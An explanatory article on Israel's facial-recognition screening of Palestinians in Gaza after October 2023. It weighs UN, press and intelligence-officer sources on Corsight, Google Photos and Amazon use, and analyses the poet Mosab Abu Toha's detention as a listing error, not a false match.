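# Facial-recognition screening of Palestinians in Gaza after October 2023

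## How did facial-recognition screening come to Gaza, and how do we know about it?

Facial-recognition screening scans the faces of people who pass a point and searches for each face in a stored set. In November 2023 the Israeli military was screening Palestinians this way inside the Gaza Strip, according to people who went through its checkpoints while fleeing from the north to the south, and to Israeli intelligence officers who later spoke to the press anonymously. Soldiers pulled some of the people fleeing out of the crowd and detained them. The program is secret, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from the displaced people and the intelligence officers.

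Facial-recognition screening came to Gaza during the war that began on 7 October 2023, when the Palestinian group Hamas led an attack on southern Israel. The attackers killed about 1,200 people and took more than 200 hostages into Gaza, according to the Israeli authorities. Israel responded with airstrikes and a ground offensive. It told residents of northern Gaza to leave, and for several hours a day it let them walk or ride south along a stretch of Salah al-Din Road, Gaza's main north–south road. The United Nations Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA), whose staff were monitoring the route, estimated in *Hostilities in the Gaza Strip and Israel Flash Update #38* (2023) that about 200,000 people used the Salah al-Din corridor between 5 and 13 November.

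### How a face search works

Face-search software finds the face in a photograph and converts it into a template, a list of numbers that is often several hundred long. A neural network computes the template, and its developers have trained it to give similar templates for pictures of the same person and dissimilar ones for pictures of different people. The software then compares two templates and produces a similarity score. A common choice is the cosine of the angle between the templates *a* and *b*, treated as vectors: *a*·*b* / (|*a*||*b*|). It equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge.

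Even a high score does not prove that two pictures show the same person, so the operator has to pick a match threshold, the score above which the system reports a match. Lowering the threshold catches more of the people the operator is looking for but also flags more strangers who resemble them, and raising it does the reverse. Poor light, a turned head or a blurred frame makes this trade-off worse, because each lowers the score for two pictures of the same person.

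Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* (2023) distinguishes two ways to use such a comparison. One-to-one verification compares a face with a single stored photo to check a claimed identity, as an airport gate does with a passport. One-to-many search compares a face with all the faces in a database to find out who the person is. That person need not claim an identity or even know about the search.

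The difference greatly affects the number of errors. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that the software wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons. At a passport gate, that error rate is negligible. But if 10,000 people walk past a camera in a day and the system compares each of them with a watch list (the people it is meant to flag) of 1,000 names, it makes ten million comparisons and produces about ten wrong alerts. If only three or four people on the list pass that day, most of the alerts will identify the wrong person. The Israeli military has not disclosed the threshold it uses in Gaza or the length of its list, so outsiders cannot do this calculation with real figures.

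A wrong alert of that kind is a false match, in which the system mistakes one person for another. Screening can also go wrong through a listing error, in which the system correctly identifies someone who should not have been on the watch list. A sharper camera or a higher threshold reduces false matches but not listing errors, because those happen earlier, when somebody decides whose name to add.

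### Face scanning in the West Bank before the war

Israel had already used such systems for several years in the West Bank, mainly in Hebron. Amnesty International describes three that appear to work together. Wolf Pack is a database meant to hold a profile of every Palestinian in the West Bank, including their permits, relatives, licence plates and whether they are wanted by the Israeli authorities. Soldiers used to consult it by phoning an operator, which could leave people standing at the roadside for a long time. With Blue Wolf, a phone app, a soldier instead photographs a person's face and receives their file, with an instruction such as detain, arrest or release. Soldiers also used the app to add people to the database. Two soldiers said units were ranked by how many faces they captured, with prizes for the winners and a top score that appears to have exceeded 1,000 a week.

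Red Wolf is the system closest to what people later described in Gaza. At checkpoints in Hebron, cameras photograph each person who enters the turnstiles, and the system searches its records for the face. The soldier on duty then sees whether the person may pass. If a face is not in the records, the soldier can link it to an identity card, and after enough passages the system recognises the person without the card. Amnesty infers from the kind of information on the soldiers' screens that Red Wolf draws on Wolf Pack. In East Jerusalem, the Israeli police control a separate camera network, Mabat 2000.

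The evidence for this is decent but indirect. Amnesty's researchers interviewed 21 people in Hebron and East Jerusalem in May and June 2022 and inspected cameras there. To learn how the systems worked, they relied on soldiers' testimonies to Breaking the Silence, an Israeli organisation of army veterans. A commander stationed in Hebron gave the main account of Red Wolf, and two other members of the military supported it. Israeli forces had acknowledged the Blue Wolf app in an instructional video but had not officially confirmed that it performs facial recognition. The state had not answered Amnesty's April 2023 letter by publication.

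That research did not cover Gaza. Israeli intelligence officers have since said that there was no facial recognition there before the war, and that they watched Hamas by tapping phones, questioning prisoners, collecting drone footage and breaking into private accounts and telecommunications systems. Amnesty reports that Israeli forces have tested biometric identification of Palestinians since 1999, and that they deployed the first such system, Basel, in Gaza before the West Bank, to control the passage of Palestinian workers in and out. It also notes that the army has written that parts of Hebron's surveillance network came from Gaza. But Amnesty does not say that either involved face search inside Gaza, so its account does not contradict the officers'. Gaza did have biometric screening before the war, which is the wider practice of checking people by body measurements such as face, iris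 or fingerprint.

Facial recognition was also much easier to do in Hebron. About 33,000 Palestinians live in the sector under Israeli control, many of them pass through the same turnstiles repeatedly, and soldiers can correct the system as they use it. On the Salah al-Din corridor, six times as many people passed through in little more than a week, and most had no reason to pass twice.

### What displaced people told the United Nations

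The earliest public account of face scanning in Gaza appeared on 15 November 2023 in an update in OCHA's *Hostilities in the Gaza Strip and Israel* (2023). The previous day, displaced people had reported that they were directed from a distance through a new checkpoint on the corridor with no soldiers in it. OCHA wrote that a surveillance system "is thought to be installed" there, and that people had to show their identity cards and undergo "what appears to be a facial recognition scan". The update also mentions reports that Israeli forces were arresting some people on the road, and anecdotal and eyewitness accounts of beatings and of people being stripped of their clothes.

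In the first version, OCHA described two checkpoints inside the unstaffed one, which makes little sense. A day later it changed this to two structures and kept that wording. The passage hardly varied after that, so its repetition in later updates is not evidence of new observations. The hedges did change, though. On 18 November OCHA attributed the account to displaced people whom its own staff had interviewed, but still wrote that Israeli forces were "reportedly" making arrests. On 20 November it dropped that word and stated the arrests and the orders to show identity cards as fact, but still referred to what "appears to be" a scan. OCHA had evidently become surer about what travellers could see for themselves, such as soldiers leading people away, but travellers could only guess what a camera was connected to.

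OCHA's interviews also don't establish how the cameras were used. People who held up an identity card in front of a camera might have been undergoing one-to-one verification or a one-to-many search, or only being photographed for later use. The interviews don't link the arrests to the scan either. On 22 November, OCHA recorded a man's statement that soldiers had detained his wife and made her hand their baby to him, but his statement doesn't indicate how they had picked her.

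OCHA's daily estimates give an idea of how many people were exposed to the checkpoint. About 8,000 people moved south on 15 November, 10,000 on 16 November, 10,000 on 18 November and 25,000 on 20 November, some 53,000 over those four days. A communications blackout, which OCHA dated from the afternoon of 16 November to late the next evening, reduced reporting. After 20 November, the movement nearly stopped. OCHA noted a marked decline on 21 November but could not quantify it, and counted only 250 people on 22 November, which it attributed largely to the expectation of a pause in the fighting. It estimated fewer than 500 people on 23 November and fewer than 400 on both 24 November, the day the pause began, and 25 November, when it was still repeating the passage about the scan.

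Compared with the earlier estimate of 200,000, these figures suggest that most people who used the corridor in November had gone through before anyone reported a scan, though cameras may already have been running unnoticed.

### What intelligence officers told The New York Times

Confirmation from the Israeli side came four months later. *How Israel is using facial recognition in Gaza* (Brumfiel, Carlson and Ramirez, 2024) recounts that some of the Palestinians who had passed the cameras contacted Sheera Frenkel, a reporter at The New York Times, to ask whether Israel was using facial recognition on them. Her article, *Israel Deploys Expansive Facial Recognition Program in Gaza* (Frenkel, 2024), appeared on 27 March 2024 and described a program that the military had started late in 2023 and had not disclosed. According to the article, the military gave cameras with the technology to soldiers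 entering Gaza and set up checkpoints with face-scanning cameras along the main roads that people were using to escape the fighting.

None of the Israeli sources gave a name, so the number of people behind each statement matters. The main ones are these:

| Statement | Who made it to Frenkel |
|---|---|
| Military intelligence, including its signals and cyber-intelligence unit, Unit 8200, runs the program with technology from the Israeli company Corsight and with Google Photos | Four intelligence officers |
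| Cameras scanned the poet Mosab Abu Toha, whom soldiers detained on 19 November, and software then found him on a list of wanted people | Three intelligence officials |
| The program collects and catalogues faces without people's knowledge or consent | Intelligence officers, military officials and soldiers (no number) |
| The search was at first for hostages and later increasingly for militants | Intelligence officials (no number) |
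| Unit 8200 had orders to draw up a "hit list" of Hamas members who took part in the 7 October attack | One officer |
| The guidelines on whom to stop were intentionally broad | One officer |
| The technology at times wrongly flagged civilians as wanted militants | One officer |

The rows can't be counted as independent evidence, since the same few people are probably the sources for several of them. Still, the program's existence has the broadest support, and it fits what displaced people had described in November without access to anything the officers knew. The claim that it flagged the wrong people comes from a single officer. The officials' version of Abu Toha's case also fills the gap in OCHA's account, because it describes a one-to-many search, in which the system first identified him and then found him on the list. He says that he had shown no identification.

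Three of the people who spoke said they did so because they thought the program was a misuse of time and resources. That view may have inclined them to dwell on failures, but it is hard to see why it would lead them to invent the program or to agree with one another about who runs it.

Frenkel also writes that the program had picked out "hundreds" of Palestinians, without saying which source supplied the figure. Nobody has published the number of people scanned, and the figure doesn't show how many of those picked out were held for days or held by mistake. Dividing it by OCHA's tens of thousands would therefore not give a detention rate.

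The officers were more forthcoming about the program's aims. They said it began as a search for the Israelis whom Hamas had taken hostage. Unit 8200 meanwhile went through security-camera footage and Hamas's own videos to identify the attackers. Once ground troops were inside Gaza, the military increasingly used the program to find anyone with ties to Hamas or other armed groups, whom it could detain for questioning. Interrogators asked Palestinian prisoners to name people in their communities who they believed belonged to Hamas, and the military then looked for those people, hoping they would supply more intelligence. A list built from prisoners' beliefs about their neighbours is open-ended and leaves far more room for listing errors than a short list of hostages, whose families can confirm every face.

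A military spokesman declined to comment on activity in Gaza but said that the army carries out necessary security and intelligence operations while trying to limit harm to uninvolved people. "Naturally, we cannot refer to operational and intelligence capabilities in this context," he added.

Much of the later writing on the subject relies on the same two sources, OCHA and The New York Times. The Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at the US military academy at West Point, published a legal analysis that draws on both for the checkpoints of November 2023, so it should not count as a third independent source. Military documents could provide separate evidence. In November 2026 The Guardian reported that, according to leaked military files, the army had moved millions of photographs of Palestinians to Amazon's servers for face matching, including some taken at checkpoints in Gaza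 early in the war. ynet's *יוצרי הסרט נז"א* (2026) points out that the newspaper did not reproduce the files.

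## How were faces matched, and what have the technology companies said?

The intelligence officers who spoke to Frenkel said that the military loads photographs of known people into a program, the program compares them with faces captured by cameras, and a soldier receives a name. The officers left out several steps in between, including those that would show how often the program misidentifies someone.

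### From a stored photo to a name

The officers mentioned a database of known persons but didn't say where its pictures came from. One plausible source is Rolling Stone, a central military database on Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. NEWSru.co.il's *Guardian* (2026), a Russian-language summary of that newspaper's reporting, lists identity-card photographs among Rolling Stone's contents, along with information on relatives, work permits and checkpoint crossings. Such a database would explain how soldiers knew Abu Toha's full legal name, but nobody has said publicly that the checkpoint he passed used it.

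The new faces came from drones and from cameras that were set up at the checkpoints or carried by soldiers. The military seems to have gone to some trouble to get good pictures on the road south. Frenkel said in a Marketplace interview, *Facial recognition part of Israel’s arsenal in Gaza war* (2024), that the army had positioned its vehicles so that people had to walk almost in single file, and had asked them to turn and face the tanks. Abu Toha assumed that a Palestinian informer was sitting there and pointing people out. No single error rate can describe the whole program, because face-search software works nearly at its best on a person who walks alone and looks towards the lens, and nearly at its worst on a crowd filmed from a drone.

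It is less clear which faces the software searched. In the officials' account of Abu Toha's case, the system first identified him and then found him on the list of wanted people. If that order is right, the software must have searched a collection wider than the watch list, because it could name someone before anyone knew whether he was wanted. A simpler system would compare each passer-by with the watch list alone and identify no one else. The interview with Marketplace supports both readings. Frenkel described a search for people on a list, but also said that the military had names and "quite a thorough profile" of people within about ten minutes. With a wider collection, there are more people the software could mistake someone for, and the army can record the movements of people it has no interest in detaining.

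The name then has to reach a soldier. Abu Toha says soldiers asked him to step out of the crowd within minutes and called him by name about half an hour later. Someone may have compared his picture with the stored one in between. The soldiers may instead have picked him out without the software and run the search afterwards, though the officials' account suggests otherwise.

Nobody has disclosed the match threshold, what the soldier sees on the screen, whether a person checks the match before a detention, or how long the Israeli military keeps the faces of people who match nobody. *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026) publishes such details for Essex Police, a British force that uses Corsight's software. The force sets the threshold at 55 on a scale from 1 to 100, has staff check each alert before acting on it, and deletes the footage within 31 days. Even if the Israeli military also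 requires a human check, it may catch few errors. Matt Mahmoudi of Amnesty International told Frenkel that soldiers were unlikely to question the technology when it identified someone as a militant.

### Corsight

The Israeli firm Cortica and the Canadian investor Awz Ventures jointly own Corsight, according to *Corsight AI* (2024), a profile by the American Quaker organisation AFSC. Corsight's website advertised accurate recognition with less than half of a face visible. In March 2024 its president, Robert Watts, wrote on LinkedIn that the software could work with "extreme angles, (even from drones,) darkness, poor quality". Watts had earlier criticised such promises from other firms. In *Facial recognition will deliver on its promise if vendors do on theirs*, an interview with the trade publication Biometric Update, he complained of companies whose "marketing engines" were far more advanced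 than their "delivery engines".

By one officer's account, the software performed much worse than advertised. He told Frenkel that Unit 8200 soon found that it struggled with grainy footage and obscured faces. When the military used it to identify the bodies of Israelis killed on 7 October, it sometimes failed to recognise injured faces. Biometric Update's *Israel is using Amazon Rekognition to locate missing and dead* also describes the police, the military and hospitals using Corsight to identify victims that October. The evidence for the failures is the officer's word, but they are unsurprising. Jennings warns of the same weakness in Essex, where an injury or surgery since the stored photo makes the software less likely to find a match.

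Those failures are misses, which leave someone unidentified. The officer also reported false positives, which Frenkel explains as cases where the program mistakenly identified a person as connected to Hamas. That could mean that the software matched the wrong face, which would be Corsight's fault, or that the person had been wrongly listed, which would not.

Test results might help show how likely false matches are. The US standards institute, NIST, runs the best-known tests of one-to-many search, but Corsight appears to have no current public result in them. The NIST figures that Corsight gave to Essex Police date from July 2022 and measure how often the software mistakes pictures of two different people for the same person. NIST set the threshold so that white men produced one false match in 1,000 comparisons, then measured the other groups at that threshold. According to Jennings, the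 rate was 1 in about 1,429 for Black men, 1 in 2,000 for white women and 1 in about 909 for Black women.

These numbers show that the software performed fairly evenly across the four groups. The testers chose the one-in-a-thousand rate themselves, so it is not evidence that the software was accurate. The results also don't indicate how well it would work in a search. Against 1,000 stored faces, that rate would produce on average one false match for every person who walked past, so anyone running a search has to set a much stricter threshold. None of the four groups corresponds to the people of Gaza.

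British tests come closer to what a checkpoint does. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, ran a Corsight product called Apollo 4 on footage from five police deployments in 2022, four in London and one in South Wales. Researchers at the University of Cambridge instead had 188 actors take part in a simulated deployment in February 2025. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports the results of both at the threshold that Essex Police use:

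| Test | Listed people whom the software found | Other people whom it wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| NPL, 18,000 stored faces | 89% | 1 in 5,700 |
| NPL, 1,800 stored faces | 89% | 1 in 57,000 |
| Cambridge, actors | 50.7% | Extremely few |

When the list of faces was ten times longer, the software found the same share of the people on it but wrongly flagged ten times as many others. Frenkel told Marketplace that programs of this kind have error rates between 1% and 10%, but a single rate doesn't separate missed matches from false ones. In the NPL test with the longer list, the software missed 11% of the people on the list and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.02% of everyone else.

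The gap between 89% and 50.7% is the more striking result because the supplier and the threshold were the same. Conditions alone can change the figure. Within the NPL test, it ranged from 93% on a day at Piccadilly Circus to 84% on a day at Oxford Circus. Corsight scored 99.8% in a trial held by the US Department of Homeland Security in 2022.

By February 2026, Essex Police had scanned about 2.6 million faces in its deployments and recorded 350 correct alerts and four false ones. It traced the first false alert to a thumbnail loaded in place of the original photograph, and another to a picture of only 1.9 kilobytes. In a third case, the person on the watchlist and the stranger looked much alike, and the score of 55.19 barely passed the threshold. In the fourth, the software matched a side view of a missing child to the wrong person with a score of 75.46, higher than any threshold the force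 had considered. After the alerts of August 2025, the force stopped its deployments and raised the minimum face size the system accepts.

The British figures are probably a best case for Gaza. NIST's tests have a similar limit, because its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* describes running laboratory prototypes on mugshots, profile views, webcam pictures and "wild" images, not finished products on a customer's cameras. The Israeli military had a customised version of Corsight's software, and nobody has said how it differed from Apollo 4. Essex Police can also reject poor pictures, whereas Unit 8200 was working partly from security footage and Hamas's own videos. People walked south in single file, which may have made matching faces at the checkpoint about as easy as on a British street, but these tests included nothing comparable to the drone footage. When Corsight AI (2026) announced the NPL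 results, the company itself stressed that lighting, movement and scale vary constantly in real use.

Corsight has not responded to the officers' account. Biometric Update's *Wars prompt questions for facial recognition providers, and obscure the answers* asked whether the company had a contract specifically to identify hostages or militants in Gaza, and whether its software or terrified neighbours had wrongly identified people as Hamas members. Corsight declined to comment.

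### Google Photos

Three officers told Frenkel that the military supplemented Corsight with Google Photos, a free photo-storage service. The app groups pictures that seem to show the same face. A user who labels a person in one picture can then search for others of that person, and the app will find them even where only part of the face is visible. The officers used this feature with their database of known persons.

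This is enough to identify a stranger. Suppose an album holds labelled pictures of 500 wanted men and a soldier adds a new photograph from a checkpoint. If the app groups the new face with one of the labelled faces, the soldier has a name for that person. The officers did not describe the procedure in this much detail, but it follows from how the app works.

One officer rated Google's matching above Corsight's, particularly when only a small part of a face was visible. The military kept using Corsight because it could customise the program. Frenkel told Marketplace that she repeatedly asked why the military still used the less accurate program and was told it was "good enough". She also said the military was not using the two systems to check each other. Requiring both programs to agree would reduce the number of people falsely matched at the checkpoint, while acting on a match from either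 would increase it.

Google replied that Google Photos "does not provide identities for unknown people in photographs". This is compatible with the officers' accounts, because the military supplied the names. Google did not deny that the military had used the app.

The Intercept asked Google how the reported use fitted the company's rules, which forbid using Google Photos to promote activities that cause "serious and immediate harm to people" (*Google Won't Say Anything About Israel Using Its Photo Software*, 2024). Joshua Cruz, a Google spokesman, declined to answer and did not respond to further questions. The Intercept considers the use at odds with the rule. Anna Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch said that whether the use broke the rule depended on how Google interpreted "serious and immediate harm", though she expected the company to act.

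Her caution seems right. Searching a private album is not obviously "promoting" anything, even if a beating follows. The Intercept also asked about a "hit list" made with Google Photos, but the officer who mentioned such a list to Frenkel spoke of an order to Unit 8200 and did not say the app had produced it. Google's AI principles give no clearer answer. They ruled out uses that contravene human rights, but a spokesperson said in 2022 that they applied to "custom AI work", and Photos is an off-the-shelf product.

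### Amazon

On 16 November 2026, The Guardian published an investigation of the Amazon upload by Harry Davies and Yuval Abraham, which drew on military sources and the leaked files. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*, a military department called Rolling Stone, which shares its name with the database, uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to an Amazon data centre near Tel Aviv. The department told Amazon in early 2024 that it wanted to analyse them with Rekognition, the company's image-analysis service.

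The upload came too late to explain the detentions of November 2023, but the army was already familiar with Rekognition. Biometric Update reported that Israeli volunteers used it in October 2023 to compare footage of the Hamas attack with photographs from the government and families, and identified about 60 missing people. The volunteers then handed the project to the military.

Accounts of the investigation differ on whether the military went on to use Rekognition to screen Palestinians:

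- The Jerusalem Post writes that the military reportedly used it early in the war to identify hostages and suspected militants, but also refers to "experiments".
- Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition* writes that "the technology" compared checkpoint photographs with military databases and flagged suspects. In context this sounds like Rekognition, but it could mean facial recognition in general.
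- BriefTea's *Israel Uploaded 3.5m Photos Of Palestinians To Amazon Face-Scanning Tool*, a short summary of a report in the newspaper Haaretz, calls it unclear whether the system ever became operational.

All of these accounts rely on the same investigation, so they do not independently corroborate one another. The upload and its purpose are the best-supported claims, since the reporters had documents for both. The evidence for operational use at checkpoints is weaker. Bureau of AI's incident database entry *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition* notes that the documents do not establish what thresholds or human review applied, or that Rekognition determined any particular detention.

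The origin of the photographs is uncertain too. ynet's introduction says that some came from checkpoints in Gaza, but its article later calls this unclear, and NEWSru.co.il reports that the journalists could not establish it. The photographs may have been identity-card photos from the Rolling Stone database. In that case, the upload would have given the military a large collection to search against rather than a record of who had passed through the checkpoints.

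Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud division, told The Guardian that it had no "visibility" into what customers run on its servers and does not discuss customers without their consent. It also rejected an allegation that soldiers had worked from its Tel Aviv offices. *Israel Uploaded 3.5M Photos of Palestinians to Amazon Facial Recognition Tech* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports, citing the investigation, that the military told Amazon the photographs were for facial recognition. Amazon's published reply does not address this claim, which could be true even if the company cannot see what its customers run.

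The military declined to discuss the upload with The Jerusalem Post, saying it does not comment on contracts and services that support its operations. In 2024, the magazines +972 and Local Call reported that the military stored intelligence from the mass surveillance of Gaza on Amazon's servers. According to Dawn's *Israeli army utilises tech giants to store data*, the military replied that it had not moved classified information or attack systems from its internal cloud to public ones. That denial would cover the 3.5 million photographs only if the military had classified them, and it has not said whether it did.

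## Why was Mosab Abu Toha detained, and what kind of error was it?

Mosab Abu Toha is a poet from Beit Lahia, in northern Gaza, who taught at a United Nations school and wrote about the war for The New Yorker. His detention is the best documented of those linked to the program, because both he and Israeli intelligence officers have described it. He can describe what soldiers did and said to him, but only the officers claim to know how the military recognised him and why it wanted him.

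### His account

Abu Toha's son Mostafa, then three, is an American citizen, and on 4 November 2023 the family's names appeared on a list of people cleared to leave Gaza for Egypt through the Rafah crossing. They set out south on the morning of 19 November. In *A Palestinian Poet’s Perilous Journey Out of Gaza*, Abu Toha writes that a soldier at the checkpoint on Salah al-Din Road was calling people out of the line by their appearance. The soldier called a young man in a yellow jacket, a white-haired man with a boy in his arms, and then Abu Toha, whom he described as a young man with a black backpack and a red-haired child. Abu Toha was holding up the family's travel documents, with his son's passport on top, but says he had shown nobody his identity card. In a radio interview, WNYC Studios' *A Harrowing Detention in Gaza*, he recalled the soldier telling people not to show their cards and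 just to look toward him.

A soldier ordered Abu Toha to put the boy down and come over. According to The Forward, his wife, Maram, described the same order to The New York Times and said soldiers threatened to shoot the rest of the family if they did not keep walking.

Abu Toha knelt in a line of about 80 people. About half an hour later he heard his full name, Mosab Mostafa Hasan Abu Toha, and soldiers put him in a smaller group of about ten. Those numbers would fit soldiers first choosing people by sight and then running facial recognition on them, though the ten may just have been the people called so far.

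Soldiers then made him strip naked, tied his hands, blindfolded him and put a numbered bracelet on his wrist. A man speaking English accused him of being a Hamas activist and said arrested Hamas members had named him. When Abu Toha asked for proof, the man slapped him and told him to prove he was not in Hamas. Soldiers later kicked him in the stomach and face, he says, and took him by truck to a detention centre at Be'er Sheva in southern Israel.

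Late the next evening, an officer who called himself Captain T. gave Abu Toha coffee and questioned him. The officer asked whether he knew of any Hamas tunnels or planned ambushes, took down the names and ages of his relatives, and said a decision might take several days. Abu Toha fell asleep while waiting to go back to his enclosure. When he woke, a soldier told him in English, "We are sorry about the mistake. You are going home." Someone else asked whether he was the writer.

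Soldiers released Abu Toha at the checkpoint on 21 November. They had held him for 54 hours, according to *Mosab Abu Toha*, an entry in the records of the Committee to Protect Journalists. They did not return the family's passports, his money or his credit cards. The entry's account of his injuries, severe pain in the nose and teeth, comes from his social media posts. He had an X-ray at a hospital the next day but got no results because the doctor's computer was not working, so the evidence for the beating is his testimony. Asked about his story, an army spokesperson said the military treats detainees in line with international standards.

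### Who put him on the list?

Within days, the military gave its reason for detaining Abu Toha. It told The New York Sun (*Prominent Palestinian Poet Arrested, Questioned Following Contact With Terrorists at Gaza*) that it had intelligence about "interactions between several civilians and terror organizations" and had questioned those civilians, including Abu Toha, whom it then released. The statement did not mention cameras. It called him a civilian and alleged contacts, a weaker claim than that of the man at the checkpoint, who had accused him of belonging to Hamas.

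Four months later, the officers told Frenkel that someone in Beit Lahia had named Abu Toha as a Hamas operative, and that his file held no specific intelligence explaining the connection. Frenkel told Marketplace that his name had come up in a single interrogation. The man at the checkpoint had spoken of several Hamas members, but interrogators have an obvious reason to exaggerate what they know.

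The two sides agree on the main point. Abu Toha said on the radio in 2023, months before the officers spoke to Frenkel, that soldiers had told him someone had named him. The officers may have known of his story by then, but they added the detail that his file was thin, which reflects badly on their service.

In Fresh Air's *'My losses started the day I was born'* (2024), Abu Toha was asked why soldiers thought he belonged to Hamas. He said he could not claim they took him because he was a poet, but he suspected that his articles in the American press had played a part. This is possible, since outsiders have not seen the file, but the little evidence available suggests otherwise. The man who accused him seemed surprised to hear that he had studied in the United States, and the question about "the writer" came only after the apology.

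The informant's motives are unknown. Some former prisoners say they were put under heavy pressure in interrogations like those in which the military asked for names. Fadi Bakr, a law student whom soldiers captured in January 2024, said interrogators showed him photographs of militants and beat him repeatedly when he denied knowing them. His account appears in *Inside the base where Israel has detained thousands of Palestinians* (Honolulu Star-Advertiser, 2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation into Sde Teiman, an army base in southern Israel. The military denied systematic abuse there. If accounts like his are accurate, some prisoners had a strong reason to give a name whether they knew one or not.

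When a camera finds someone a prisoner named, an interrogator can also ask that person for more names. Unless somebody checks the names, each round of questioning moves further from anyone the military had evidence against.

The criteria for stopping people were so broad because the military wanted to gather more intelligence, and someone with no role in Hamas may still know where a tunnel is. Captain T.'s questions fit that aim. For the military, questioning the wrong man takes a few hours of an interrogator's time, while letting a fighter walk south could lead to deaths. A commander who weighs only those two outcomes will stop many people.

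### Why "misidentification" is the wrong word

Press summaries usually describe Abu Toha's case as a failure of face matching. Israel Hayom's *NYT* says the system "mistakenly matched" his face to a list of wanted people. L'Orient Today's *Israel is using facial recognition in Gaza* cites him as an example of a misidentified civilian, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 659* lists his detention as one of the program's misidentifications.

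All three rely on Frenkel's article, which does not support the word. By the officials' account, the system identified Abu Toha correctly, and the soldiers called out his correct name. He was also the man the informant had named, so nobody had confused him with a namesake. Frenkel told Marketplace that the mistake was in the intelligence. If the officers told her the truth and Abu Toha has no ties to Hamas, it was a listing error. He has always said he has none, and the military has never shown otherwise.

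Only the military could have prevented that error, by keeping him off its list. Emelie Andersin, a legal scholar at Leiden University, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* that facial recognition can identify someone but cannot assess whether that person is a civilian.

Abu Toha's listing was an error even by the military's standards if the list was meant for Hamas operatives, as the soldier's apology suggests. The broad guidelines suggest that it was instead meant for people whom a prisoner had mentioned and whom the military wanted to question. In that case, the program did what its managers wanted when it picked out a man with an empty file, and there are probably many more like him.

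False matches may have happened as well, but the officer who told Frenkel of false positives gave no number and no names.

### How many people would each error stop?

As a made-up example, suppose 10,000 people pass a checkpoint in a day and 200 of them are on the watch list, including 60 who have no tie to any armed group. The software recognises 90% of the listed people and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else.

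The number of people whom soldiers wrongly stop is then

*W* = *h* × *w* + *f* × (*N* − *L*),

where *N* is the number of people who pass, *L* the number of them on the list, *w* the number wrongly on it, *h* the share of listed people whom the software recognises, and *f* the share of unlisted people whom it wrongly flags. The first term is 0.9 × 60 = 54 people stopped through listing errors. The second is 0.001 × 9,800, or about 10 people stopped through false matches. Soldiers also stop 126 people who do have ties to an armed group, so about a third of the 190 stops are wrong.

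Changing the assumptions, which are all equally hypothetical, gives these results:

| Hypothetical case | Stopped through listing errors | Stopped through false matches | Wrongly stopped in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 54 | 10 | 64 |
| Better software: recognises 99%, wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 | 59 | 0 | 59 |
| Same software, with 50 of the 60 wrong names removed | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| Poor footage and a low match threshold: recognises 50%, wrongly flags 1 in 100 | 30 | 98 | 128 |

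Better software nearly eliminates false matches, but it stops five more of the wrongly listed people because it is better at finding everyone on the list. As *h* approaches 1 and *f* approaches 0, *W* approaches *w*, so perfect software would stop every wrongly listed person who walked past. The last row shows that false matches can still be the larger problem when pictures are bad, as they may be in drone footage.

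No one has published an error rate of either kind for Gaza. The example's assumption that 30% of the people on the watch list are there wrongly is based on figures from Sde Teiman. Commanders there told The New York Times that about 4,000 detainees had passed through by late May 2024 and that at least 1,200 of them had turned out to be civilians. But soldiers had captured those people in many ways, including in raids and after firefights, so the 30% does not measure how many people are wrongly on the watch list.

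Other detention figures have the same limit and are disputed. +972 Magazine's *Israeli intelligence data*, a joint investigation with Local Call and The Guardian, compared 6,000 people arrested in Gaza and held in Israel with a classified army database of fighters. As of May 2025, the database listed only 1,450 members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as arrested. The military said the figures were wrong and that some detainees had taken part in terrorist activity without belonging to a group. It said about 3,800 people had been classed as unlawful combatants, the Israeli legal category for such detainees. About 2,200 of the 6,000 were therefore not classed that way, though a few hundred of them may have been facing criminal charges or still under assessment.

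### Would a human catch the mistake?

Evidence about Lavender, another Israeli system, gives some support to Matt Mahmoudi's argument that soldiers are unlikely to question a match. Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and its list of potential bombing targets reportedly reached 37,000 people. According to Fortune (2024), which summarised an investigation by +972 Magazine, intelligence officers said they knew Lavender was only 90% accurate but spent seconds on each name, mostly confirming that the target was a man. Andersin uses the term "automation bias" for people's general tendency to rely on a recommendation without verifying it.

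The comparison with Lavender is imperfect because Lavender's users were choosing people to bomb from a very long list, whereas a soldier at a checkpoint has the person in front of him and can ask questions. NZ Herald quotes an intelligence official as saying that an officer must sign off on any recommendation from the military's "big data processing" systems. A sign-off that takes a few seconds is little evidence of careful review, but the rule does mean that an officer is supposed to check each recommendation.

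Abu Toha's case is weak evidence for Mahmoudi's argument because the match was correct. Even a very sceptical soldier who compared the stored photograph with his face would have concluded that the software was right. Someone could have caught the mistake only by checking why his name was in the file. The man who slapped him cited what prisoners had said, rather than the software's match, and put the burden of proof on Abu Toha.

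Defenders of the program can reasonably argue that soldiers can undo a stop for questioning, unlike an air strike, and that an interrogator can find out things that no camera can. Police forces everywhere question people who turn out to be innocent. In a statement on detention figures in general, the Israeli military (IDF, 2025) argued that releases show that it "conducts a thorough review process", not that the detentions were unjustified. Questioning is a better way to catch listing errors than improved software, because it is the first point at which anyone can test an informant's claim against the person himself.

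Abu Toha's two days in custody partly support this. Captain T. listened to him, and the apology came the same night. In The New Arab's *Mosab Abu Toha on escaping Israeli terror* (2024), he recalled that his interrogator's tone changed after about an hour. If an hour of questions was enough to clear him, the military could have asked them at the checkpoint. Instead, it questioned him more than a day later, after soldiers had stripped him, beaten him and driven him to another part of the country.

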